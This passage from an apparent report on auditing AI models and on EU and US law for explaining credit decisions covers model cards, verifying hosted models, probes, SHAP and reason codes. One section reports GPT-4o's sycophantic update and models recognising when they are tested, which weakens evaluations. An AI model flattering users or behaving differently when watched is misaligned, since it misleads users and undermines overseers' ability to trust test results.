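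Cards can also be wrong when first published. OpenAI revised some health results on the GPT-6 Astra card 19 days after publishing it, because it had misconfigured the tests. A risk department that filed the card on the first day has the wrong figures for those results. The card's scores for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI launched.

### Checking which model answers

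A lender that runs a model on its own servers can easily check the version by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with one from the vendor. It cannot do this with a model it reaches over the internet. If the lender pays for a hosted language model to extract income figures from payslips, for example, the provider could save money by sending some of the requests to a cheaper model without telling the lender.

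*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) states the auditor's problem formally. The advertised model assigns a probability $P_{spec}(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The auditor sees only responses drawn from the provider's real system, $P_{actual}(y \mid x)$, and has to judge whether the two distributions are the same. A good test should rarely flag an honest provider, rarely miss a substituted model, and keep working when the provider tries to defeat it.

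Checking whether a provider runs the advertised model is difficult because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They may, for instance, use different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the responses are). *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore measures how unlikely each response would be from the advertised model across a range of temperatures. A different model tends to write some responses that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any of those temperatures.

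The test used 143,955 responses from commercial services. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a provider diverted a tenth of its requests to another model, the test detected the diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Rival methods that allowed for the same honest variation detected no diversions with 200 requests.

These are good results for such a subtle substitution, but they would not settle a dispute. With a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false-alarm rate, only about a third of alarms would be correct if one provider in twenty were cheating. The lender could reasonably question the provider after an alarm, but not accuse it of cheating.

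The method also requires the auditor to calculate the advertised model's probabilities, which is practical only if the developer has published the weights. Customers of closed models usually see only a fixed interface and have to check afterwards. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods that rely only on output behaviour or writing style often do poorly against realistic substitution in these conditions.

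### When test results do not predict use

Tests can miss a problem even when they use the right version and settings. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. By OpenAI's account, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the favourable test results and user feedback. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

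Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they caused the problem. One change rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial also relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it was badly suited to catching a fault that people like. Any model card that accurately reported those tests would still have misled readers about the model.

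Another difficulty is that more capable models can often tell when they are being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported this of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found signs of such awareness in the model's written reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found them in 41.1% of its own test runs at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

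OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground.

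The tests still have some value. When OpenAI left out every replayed task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this correction works only for awareness that the model puts into words. It is also unclear which way this awareness biases the results, since a model that believes it is in a simulation might behave better because it expects a grade, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake.

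The test results of a credit network with forty inputs can mislead, even though the network can't detect that it is being tested. The vendor has repayment records only for people who got a loan, so the accuracy on the model card describes past borrowers. The lender, however, uses the network on everyone who applies, including the kinds of people whom earlier lenders turned away.

### How to train a probe

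The card covers the model's outputs. The vendor also made a claim about what happens inside the model, that it "does not encode ethnicity", and based it on a probe. Training one takes three steps:

1. The vendor runs applicants of known ethnicity through the finished network, which does not change during the exercise, and records each one's activations at one layer as a list of numbers $h$.
2. It uses most of the applicants to fit a classifier. The simplest is a linear probe, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to a given group and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.
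3. It tests the classifier on the remaining applicants and compares its accuracy with what someone could achieve by guessing.

The last step can go badly wrong when the groups differ in size. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants belong to the majority, and the model refuses 160 of them (20%) and 80 of the 200 minority applicants (40%). Most applicants are from the majority among both the refused and the accepted, so the best way to guess someone's ethnicity from the model's decision is to always guess "majority". That guess is right 80% of the time, with or without the decisions. Measured by accuracy, a probe trained on the decisions would therefore do no better than chance, although the model refuses minority applicants twice as often.

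A fairer measure averages the accuracy for the two groups. On that measure, guessing "minority" for every refused applicant scores 60%, compared with 50% for chance. The vendor reported that its probe did barely better than chance, and the lender should have asked which measure the vendor used.

### Control tasks

High accuracy needs checking too, because a flexible probe may learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every distinct word a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are meaningless, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which. Hewitt and Liang call the difference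 between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe correctly identified about 97% of parts of speech and about 71% of the random labels, a selectivity of 26 percentage points. A probe that was a small neural network also identified 97% of parts of speech, but it got about 93% of the random labels, so its selectivity was under 5 points. The second probe's nearly perfect score is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe does almost as well on random labels.

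Control tasks guard against reading too much into a probe's success. The vendor's probe failed, possibly because it was too simple. Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and an applicant belongs to the minority exactly when the two match. Neither activation is informative alone, so a linear probe trained in the usual way gives every applicant a 50% probability of belonging to the minority. But multiplying the two activations always reveals the applicant's group, and the later layers of a neural network can do something equivalent.

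A probe can miss information that a network holds in a simple form if the probe tests for different categories from the ones the network uses. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while probes that were small neural networks got fewer than 2% wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then made linear probes work by labelling each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour. A credit network might likewise separate recent immigrants from everyone else, which a probe for the vendor's standard ethnic categories could miss.

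### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this to the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, deleted the part of the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat guessing. Then they ran the rest of BERT on what remained and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

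Removing broad information about parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%. Randomly deleting the same amount of the activations lowered it only to about 90%, so most of the damage came from losing that particular information. Removing information about where phrases begin made practically no difference, even though a probe could read that information with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. BERT's activations contained both kinds of information, but only the first mattered much to its predictions.

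The same test on the credit model would show how many decisions change when information about ethnicity is deleted. But the test needs a probe that can find that information, and the vendor's probe found none. Even with a better probe, the results would need careful interpretation, because deleting information about ethnicity may also delete some information about income. The table lists the conclusions each result would justify.

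| Result for the credit model | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe clearly beats guessing and does poorly on a control task | Ethnicity is readable at this layer | Whether the model uses it |
| The probe does no better than guessing | This kind of probe could not read ethnicity at this layer, for these applicants | Whether another probe, layer or set of categories would work |
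| Removing the information changes decisions | Decisions depend on what the vendor removed | Whether that was ethnicity or something correlated with it |
| Removing the information changes nothing | Decisions do not depend on the form of the information that the vendor removed | Whether the model uses it in another form or elsewhere |

The vendor's claim that the model "does not encode ethnicity" covers every layer and every possible form of the information. The vendor could truthfully have written that a linear probe at a named layer failed to predict the ethnicity of a stated sample of past applicants.

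### Stronger claims from interventions

Interpretability researchers could object that this judges probes by their weakest use. Li and colleagues not only read the Othello board from the network's activations but also edited the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit it. Editing information that the network did not use would not have changed its moves. This is much better evidence that the network uses the information than the probe's accuracy alone. If a vendor edited its network's apparent record of ethnicity and refusals changed, the vendor would have good reason for alarm.

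Testing an explanation by editing a model's activations does not show conclusively how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such an edit can produce the expected change by activating a pathway that is otherwise dormant. The edit then appears to confirm an explanation that is wrong for ordinary inputs.

There may also be no single correct explanation to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is true". Several circuits, meaning parts of the network, could each reproduce its whole behaviour. A single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. Many explanations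 therefore fit one model whose every number is known, which is the reverse of the problem with SHAP, where many models fit one explanation.

The networks were tiny, so the results may not carry over to larger ones, although a larger network has more parts to combine into possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique, as long as it predicts what the model will do and allows people to control it. That standard seems right for an engineer repairing a model. It is less helpful to a vendor that wants to cite one internal explanation as proof that ethnicity plays no part, because another explanation might fit the network equally well.

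The lender's compliance staff wanted to know whether the model treats ethnic groups differently. They could have tested this without looking inside the network, by comparing refusal rates for a sample of applicants whose ethnicity they knew or could estimate. Bordt and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. Unequal rates, such as the 20% and 40% in the earlier example, would not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debts, but they would have given the staff a reason to investigate.

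## What must European operators explain to the people affected?

If the lender refuses an applicant in the European Union, the applicant can demand an explanation, mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

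Scholars long disputed whether those words amount to a right to an explanation (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, 2024). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

### A good score and a refusal

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose how the assessment worked. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her.

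In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had infringed Article 15. The company had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". The court held that this did not let her understand how the score was produced. The decision became final. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, concluded that D&B had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

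CK challenged the council before Vienna's Administrative Court, which saw clear indications that D&B's information was incorrect. D&B had disclosed a score showing very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had rated CK as unable to afford €10 a month. The court reasoned that if she could not verify an explanation, any controller could answer an access request with incorrect information.

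The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should give CK the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought D&B should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required D&B to disclose all of this.

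### What the CJEU required

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. This explanation is meant to let the person contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

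The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. It said that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because most people could not follow either. The controller should find a simple way to convey its rationale or criteria. It cannot use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse for not explaining it, and the person must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision.

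The CJEU then considered why CK's score and her refusal did not match. If D&B had merely failed to send her the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she was entitled to see it. If the two results really differed, D&B had to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result.

This second point applies to the gap between a model and its explanation. If the lender's letters explain a simple formula that poorly approximates the network's decisions about self-employed applicants, the lender could not defend the letters by showing that it explained the formula correctly, because the formula did not decide those applications. A letter would fail for the same reason if it was based on an outdated version of the network or cited an input the network does not have.

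### Whether a SHAP summary is enough

The CJEU did not discuss SHAP. A ranked list of reasons is concise, and a lender could argue that it is a simple statement of the criteria the lender relied on, and that the court expressly did not require the full algorithm.

However, the explanation may not show which data the lender used. A letter with two reasons leaves out most of the forty inputs, and some versions of SHAP assign importance to inputs that the model doesn't use. To fix this, the lender could list every input and choose a version of SHAP that assigns no importance to unused ones.

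The procedure is harder to explain. In the two-model example, a SHAP summary gives a missed payment and high card balances equal weight, whether the model adds two separate penalties or penalises only the combination. An applicant contesting the refusal would argue differently against each procedure. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU says the person must understand which data the controller used "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but by that standard the SHAP summary is insufficient. The 2019 Austrian decision supports the same conclusion, since the SHAP summary for this applicant amounts to roughly "equal weighting".

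Fresz and colleagues compared what several fields of European law require of explanations with what explanation methods can deliver. They concluded that the methods do not fully meet the requirements, especially on correctness, their term for fidelity.

A SHAP summary alone therefore probably does not satisfy the ruling, although a national court without an expert might accept one. The lender would be safer if it also stated the applicant's estimated probability of default, the threshold and the inputs, and described any joint effect that decided the case.

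### Saying what would have changed the result

The CJEU also suggested that a national court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent if it tells the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. The lender can work this out by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the deployed model, so the answer does not depend on a surrogate or on how SHAP fills in missing inputs.

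Such an answer separates the two models that SHAP could not, because only the one that penalises the combination would have accepted the applicant with low card balances. But it still fits many models. A third model might also accept the applicant with low card balances, yet refuse them if they had instead avoided the missed payment, and "You would have been accepted with lower card balances" would be true of both this model and the one that penalises the combination.

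An applicant who plans to pay down the cards can rely on the sentence whichever of the two models the lender has. Which model the lender has does matter to an auditor who wants to know how it treats other people, and to an applicant who would find it easier to change something else. The lender chooses which changes to report, and may have many to choose from. Testing one alternative value for each of forty inputs takes forty runs, but some refusals will depend on a pair of inputs, and there are 780 pairs.

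The CJEU's wording also concerns what would have happened at the time of the lender's original decision. If the vendor retrains the network before the applicant returns, lower card balances may no longer be enough. The judgment does not oblige the lender to honour its earlier answer, so it should state which version of the model the answer describes.

### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

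Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, whether the secret belongs to the controller or to someone else. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

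The lender therefore cannot refuse to give an applicant an explanation merely because its licence treats the network as the vendor's secret. But the lender may not have the information the authority wants. Under Article 58, the authority can demand information from controllers and from processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. A vendor that only licenses software and never handles applicants' data is neither. Unless the licence obliges the vendor to help, the lender has to explain the network using the model card and whatever it can learn by running the network.

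It is also unclear who checks that an explanation is true. The Vienna court asked whether an authority or court should verify the explanation's accuracy as well as the claim of secrecy, but the CJEU's answer covers only the balancing of interests. The applicant is owed a true explanation but isn't guaranteed the means to test it. The authority can investigate, but usually someone must first suspect a problem. An applicant who receives a plausible but wrong letter has no reason to suspect one, unlike CK, who was refused despite a very good score.

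### When the supplier of a score makes the decision

Although the phone operator had turned CK down, D&B had to explain the refusal. The CJEU had paused her case while it decided *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a similar case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

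The CJEU rejected this division of roles. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

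SCHUFA's scoring therefore needed one of the three exceptions in Article 22. The German court had looked to a national law on scoring for an exception, but seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

Who must explain what depends on who calculates the score. In the running example, the lender operates the network on its own servers, and the vendor never receives an applicant's data or sends anyone a score. Under the SCHUFA judgment, such a vendor does not seem to be the decision-maker, so the lender owes the applicant the whole explanation.

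Suppose instead that the vendor ran a scoring business like SCHUFA's, and the lender refused nearly everyone with a low score. The vendor would have to explain the score. The lender's automatic refusal could count as a second decision, and only the lender could explain its threshold. The vendor might truthfully tell an applicant that a 92% chance of repayment is good, while the lender requires 94%. The applicant would face much the same contradiction as CK, and would need explanations from both companies to resolve it.

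"Strongly" leaves room for dispute. The score would probably not count as a decision if the lender's staff weighed it against other evidence and often departed from it, but it probably would if they approved nearly every refusal without looking further. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22, so misjudging whether a score counts as a decision can be expensive.

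### The AI Act's separate duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties between the developers ("providers") and operators ("deployers") of high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment. Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that operators can interpret the output, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions include the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They resemble a model card, but the law requires developers to write them.

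Article 26 requires the operator to follow the instructions and to monitor the system based on them. A lender that does this should notice if the network performs worse than the instructions state. It has less reason to look for behaviour that the instructions do not mention.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a separate right for the person affected to get an explanation from the operator. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

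Article 86 therefore matters most when a member of staff makes the final decision and Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. But Recital 171, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so an operator could argue that the output was only one factor. Article 86 also lacks the CJEU's phrase "actually applied", although an explanation that misdescribes the decision could hardly be meaningful. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which would make the Article 86 right similar to the GDPR right.

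### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses for which duties were postponed.

| Provision | Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Controller explains automated decisions, and makes them only under an exception | May 2018 | Unchanged |
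| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer supplies instructions for use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Operator follows the instructions and monitors the system | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Operator explains individual decisions | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

It is unclear whether the right to an explanation already applies to credit systems. The omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and the right is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. The general starting date in the consolidated *Article 113* is still 2 August 2026, so the right appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could argue that Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to a list in Annex III, which the omnibus did not postpone.

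The lender can also point to the amended Article 111, which, read literally, exempts its current network from Article 86 even after December 2027. Under that article, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant change, and a vendor has an incentive to describe its updates as minor. Until a court rules on these points, the lender's applicants should rely on the GDPR.

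The GDPR may change too. The European Commission's wider digital package of November 2025 proposed loosening Article 22. It would also let controllers refuse, delay or charge for access requests on several grounds, including that the request is not exclusively about data protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as credit. The change to access requests could matter as much here, because an applicant who wants an explanation to prepare a discrimination claim has a purpose beyond data protection.

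These amendments are not law, so Article 22 still reads as it did when the CJEU interpreted it. A first compromise among the member states dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February and that negotiations between the two will start only after that.

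### Why an explanation cannot rule out discrimination

Under EU law, the lender's letters would be a weak defence against a claim that the network discriminates, even if every letter is accurate and lists only financial reasons.

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination in access to services available to the public. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

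Evidence of indirect discrimination has to concern groups. If the network refuses minority applicants twice as often as majority applicants, as in the earlier example, the lender may still truthfully cite debts and short credit histories in every refusal letter. The letters do not reveal the difference in refusal rates, because they include neither the applicants' ethnicity nor the number of people the lender accepted.

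The lender could try to justify the difference by showing that its criteria predict default. But whether a model is necessary depends partly on the alternatives. One of the models the vendor rejected might have been just as accurate while refusing fewer minority applicants, and nobody could learn that from an explanation of the chosen network, even a complete one.

A SHAP explanation may not rule out direct discrimination, even though it concerns the grounds for a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that a continuous input with a SHAP value near zero can still strongly affect the score near the applicant's own values. That input might be the average income of the applicant's neighbourhood, which could stand in for ethnicity. Reading a simple model's whole formula would at least show whether ethnicity was an input, but not whether the other inputs disadvantaged one group.

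An explanation can still help an applicant start a claim. Once the applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the directive requires the defendant to prove there was none. A letter that cites the applicant's postcode might contribute to that presumption. If the letter cites only debts, it does little to rebut the presumption.

The GDPR points towards the same kind of evidence. In its SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU said that a national law authorising automated decisions must require measures to prevent "discriminatory effects". Finding such effects means comparing outcomes between groups, which may be difficult for a lender that does not know its applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR restricts the use of such data, and the AI Act's original exception for detecting bias covered only developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment extended that exception to operators,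 for exceptional cases where the data are strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The lender's compliance staff, who skipped further discrimination tests because of the vendor's probe report, now have a possible legal basis for running them.

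## What reasons must United States lenders be able to prove accurate?

American law also requires lenders to give their reasons, and applicants don't have to know about a right of access first. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, lenders must give specific reasons in writing whenever they take "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The lender must either send the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues to implement the Act, adds that the statement must indicate the principal reasons.

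### What counts as an accurate reason

The official interpretations of Regulation B, quoted in CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), require a lender to give applicants reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender cannot simply say that applicants failed its internal standards or scored too low. If it uses a scoring system, it may list only factors that it scored, so it could not give the invented reason "employment stability", which is not among the network's forty inputs. It also may not leave out a principal reason because the applicant would find it odd; the interpretations give the example of "age of automobile".

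However, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the American duty is narrower than the European one. In the earlier example, two models gave a missed payment and high card balances equal SHAP values. A letter naming both factors is accurate under either model, although paying down the cards would secure the loan under only one of them.

The rules also prescribe no single method for deciding which reasons are principal, and they discourage lenders from giving more than four, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023). In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the lender that omitted the credit-use figure could argue that the figure's share of the score was too small for it to be a principal reason. The applicant could reply that correcting it would have helped most. Listing all four factors in the letter would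 have avoided the dispute, but four reasons may not cover every factor that matters in a network with forty inputs.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes a separate duty on anyone who uses a credit score in taking adverse action based on a consumer report, including landlords, employers and insurers (CFPB 2024, Circular 2023-03). They must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it, in order of their effect. The maximum is usually four factors, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them.

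The key factors explain a credit score, but ECOA requires the reasons for the lender's decision. Suppose a lender buys a score from a credit bureau but also refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score. The bureau might list old late payments as the key factors, even though the lender refused the applicant because of the bankruptcy. If the lender copies the bureau's list into its refusal letter, the letter may accurately explain the bureau's model but not the lender's decision. Under Regulation B's official interpretations, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA.

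### From SHAP values to a sentence

SHAP produces a number for each input, and the lender has to turn those numbers into sentences. The lender chooses what to compare the applicant with, ranks the inputs, groups related ones and matches the groups to standard phrases known as reason codes. Each step can change the reasons given in the letter to the applicant.

The official interpretations allow lenders to compare an applicant with the average for all applicants, or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. They also allow other methods that give substantially similar results, but the two named methods can give different results from each other. Suppose a simple model adds 0.04 to an applicant's risk score for each percentage point of their credit limit in use, and 0.5 for each recent inquiry. The applicant is using 60% of the limit and has five recent inquiries.

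| Comparison group | Typical credit use | Typical inquiries | Risk attributed to credit use | Risk attributed to inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50% | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Applicants who barely passed | 30% | 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Inquiries are listed first in the letter under the first comparison, and credit use is listed first under the second. The model is linear and the arithmetic is exact, so better software would not determine which reason comes first.

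When the software ranks the inputs, it should consider only those that raised the applicant's risk. If it ranks them by the size of their effect and ignores the sign, a long credit history that lowered the risk by 2.5 ranks above a missed payment that raised it by 1.5. The letter might then give length of credit history as a reason for refusal, even though it helped the applicant. One of the commercial tools that Blattner and Spiess tested ranked inputs this way.

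Grouping matters most for models with many similar inputs. A model may have separate inputs for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. If each adds 0.8, unrelated inputs that add 1 each could push all three off the list of reasons, even though late payments add 2.4 in total. Summing each group fixes this, but values within a group can then cancel out. If high card balances add 2 and a high credit limit subtracts 2, a group called "credit cards" totals zero, and the applicant isn't told about the balances.

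The lender then has to match each group to a phrase, often from the sample list in Regulation B. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB considered a model that rejects an applicant because of their profession. The agency thought "insufficient projected income" would probably be an inadequate reason, even if the lender believed profession mattered because it was linked to income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would also probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

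### Tests of commercial explanation tools

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, to test whether commercial tools at least pick out the right inputs. They trained four models to predict serious default within two years, using American credit bureau records on people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs, while an XGBoost model and a larger neural network used 652. The researchers set the cut-off for refusal at a 10% probability of default and sampled 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model would refuse. For each refusal, five companies' tools and four open-source ones then identified four inputs as the drivers.

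Nobody had a list of true reasons to compare these with, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they found another applicant who closely resembled the refused applicant on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it would, something other than those four inputs probably mattered. In the second, they changed the four inputs, generally in the refused applicant's favour, and ran the model again. The table gives average results for the two models with 652 inputs.

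| How the tool chose the four inputs | Neighbours accepted (lower is better) | Change in default probability | Refused applicants now accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (four tools) | 4% | −4 percentage points | 13% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | +1 percentage point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The other two tools ranked SHAP values by size and ignored their sign. The model accepted 24% of neighbours with the worse of the two. A lender could therefore buy a respectable product and send out reasons only slightly better than random. The type of model also matters, since LIME did much better on the logistic regression.

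The four best tools beat random choice, which is easy when most of the 652 inputs hardly matter, but they also beat a harder benchmark, the inputs most closely correlated with the ones they had named. These results are more favourable to SHAP than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, though the task was easier because Blattner and Spiess largely assumed that the favourable direction of change was known.

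Even with the best type of tool, most applicants would still have been refused after the four changes. The stated reasons could still be accurate, because many of these applicants were far above the cut-off and a model with 652 inputs gives little weight to any single input. But accurate reasons can be poor advice. When the researchers asked companies for a realistic route to approval within a year, the proposals worked for an average of 27% of applicants under the larger neural network. The most successful tool reached 73%, but only by proposing an average of 538 changes per applicant. For more than a third of applicants, a company's route to approval under this model shared no inputs with the reasons it had given for the refusal.

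The best tools also gave different results. On the two larger models, any two of these tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, or just over two when the researchers grouped inputs by subject and type of loan. Two lenders using the same model could therefore send the same applicant different letters, and both lenders might comply with Regulation B.

These models were fairly basic and did not go through the repeated testing and revision that a lender would normally do. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they could not test how well lenders turn inputs into sentences.

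### What the CFPB withdrew

In May 2022, the CFPB said in Circular 2022-03 that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. It added that a lender's lack of understanding of its own methods was "not a cognizable defense". The lender in the running example therefore could not excuse a wrong letter by saying that the vendor never explained the network.

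In the circular's first endnote, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It added that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB did not say how to validate an explanation or how accurate one had to be.

The lender could do much of this by rerunning the deployed network. For each refusal, it could set one input at a time to the comparison group's value and record how far the predicted risk falls. This would expose any reason based on an input that had no effect or helped the applicant. It would also have caught the omitted credit-use figure in Shanklin and colleagues' example. It would miss cases where either of two problems alone is enough for the same penalty, because fixing only one leaves the risk unchanged. Someone would still have to check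 that the wording of the letter matches the inputs.

In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the CFPB said that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was inaccurate. They had to change the form or write in the real reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. According to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the agency had decided not to enforce these documents while it reviewed its guidance, and the withdrawal was not necessarily final. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

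The Federal Register notice (2022) describes Circular 2022-03 as a general statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements on lenders. Most of what the CFPB said in the two circulars came from the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretations. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency amended Regulation B in April 2026 but left the section on adverse action notices unchanged.

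| Source of the rule | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
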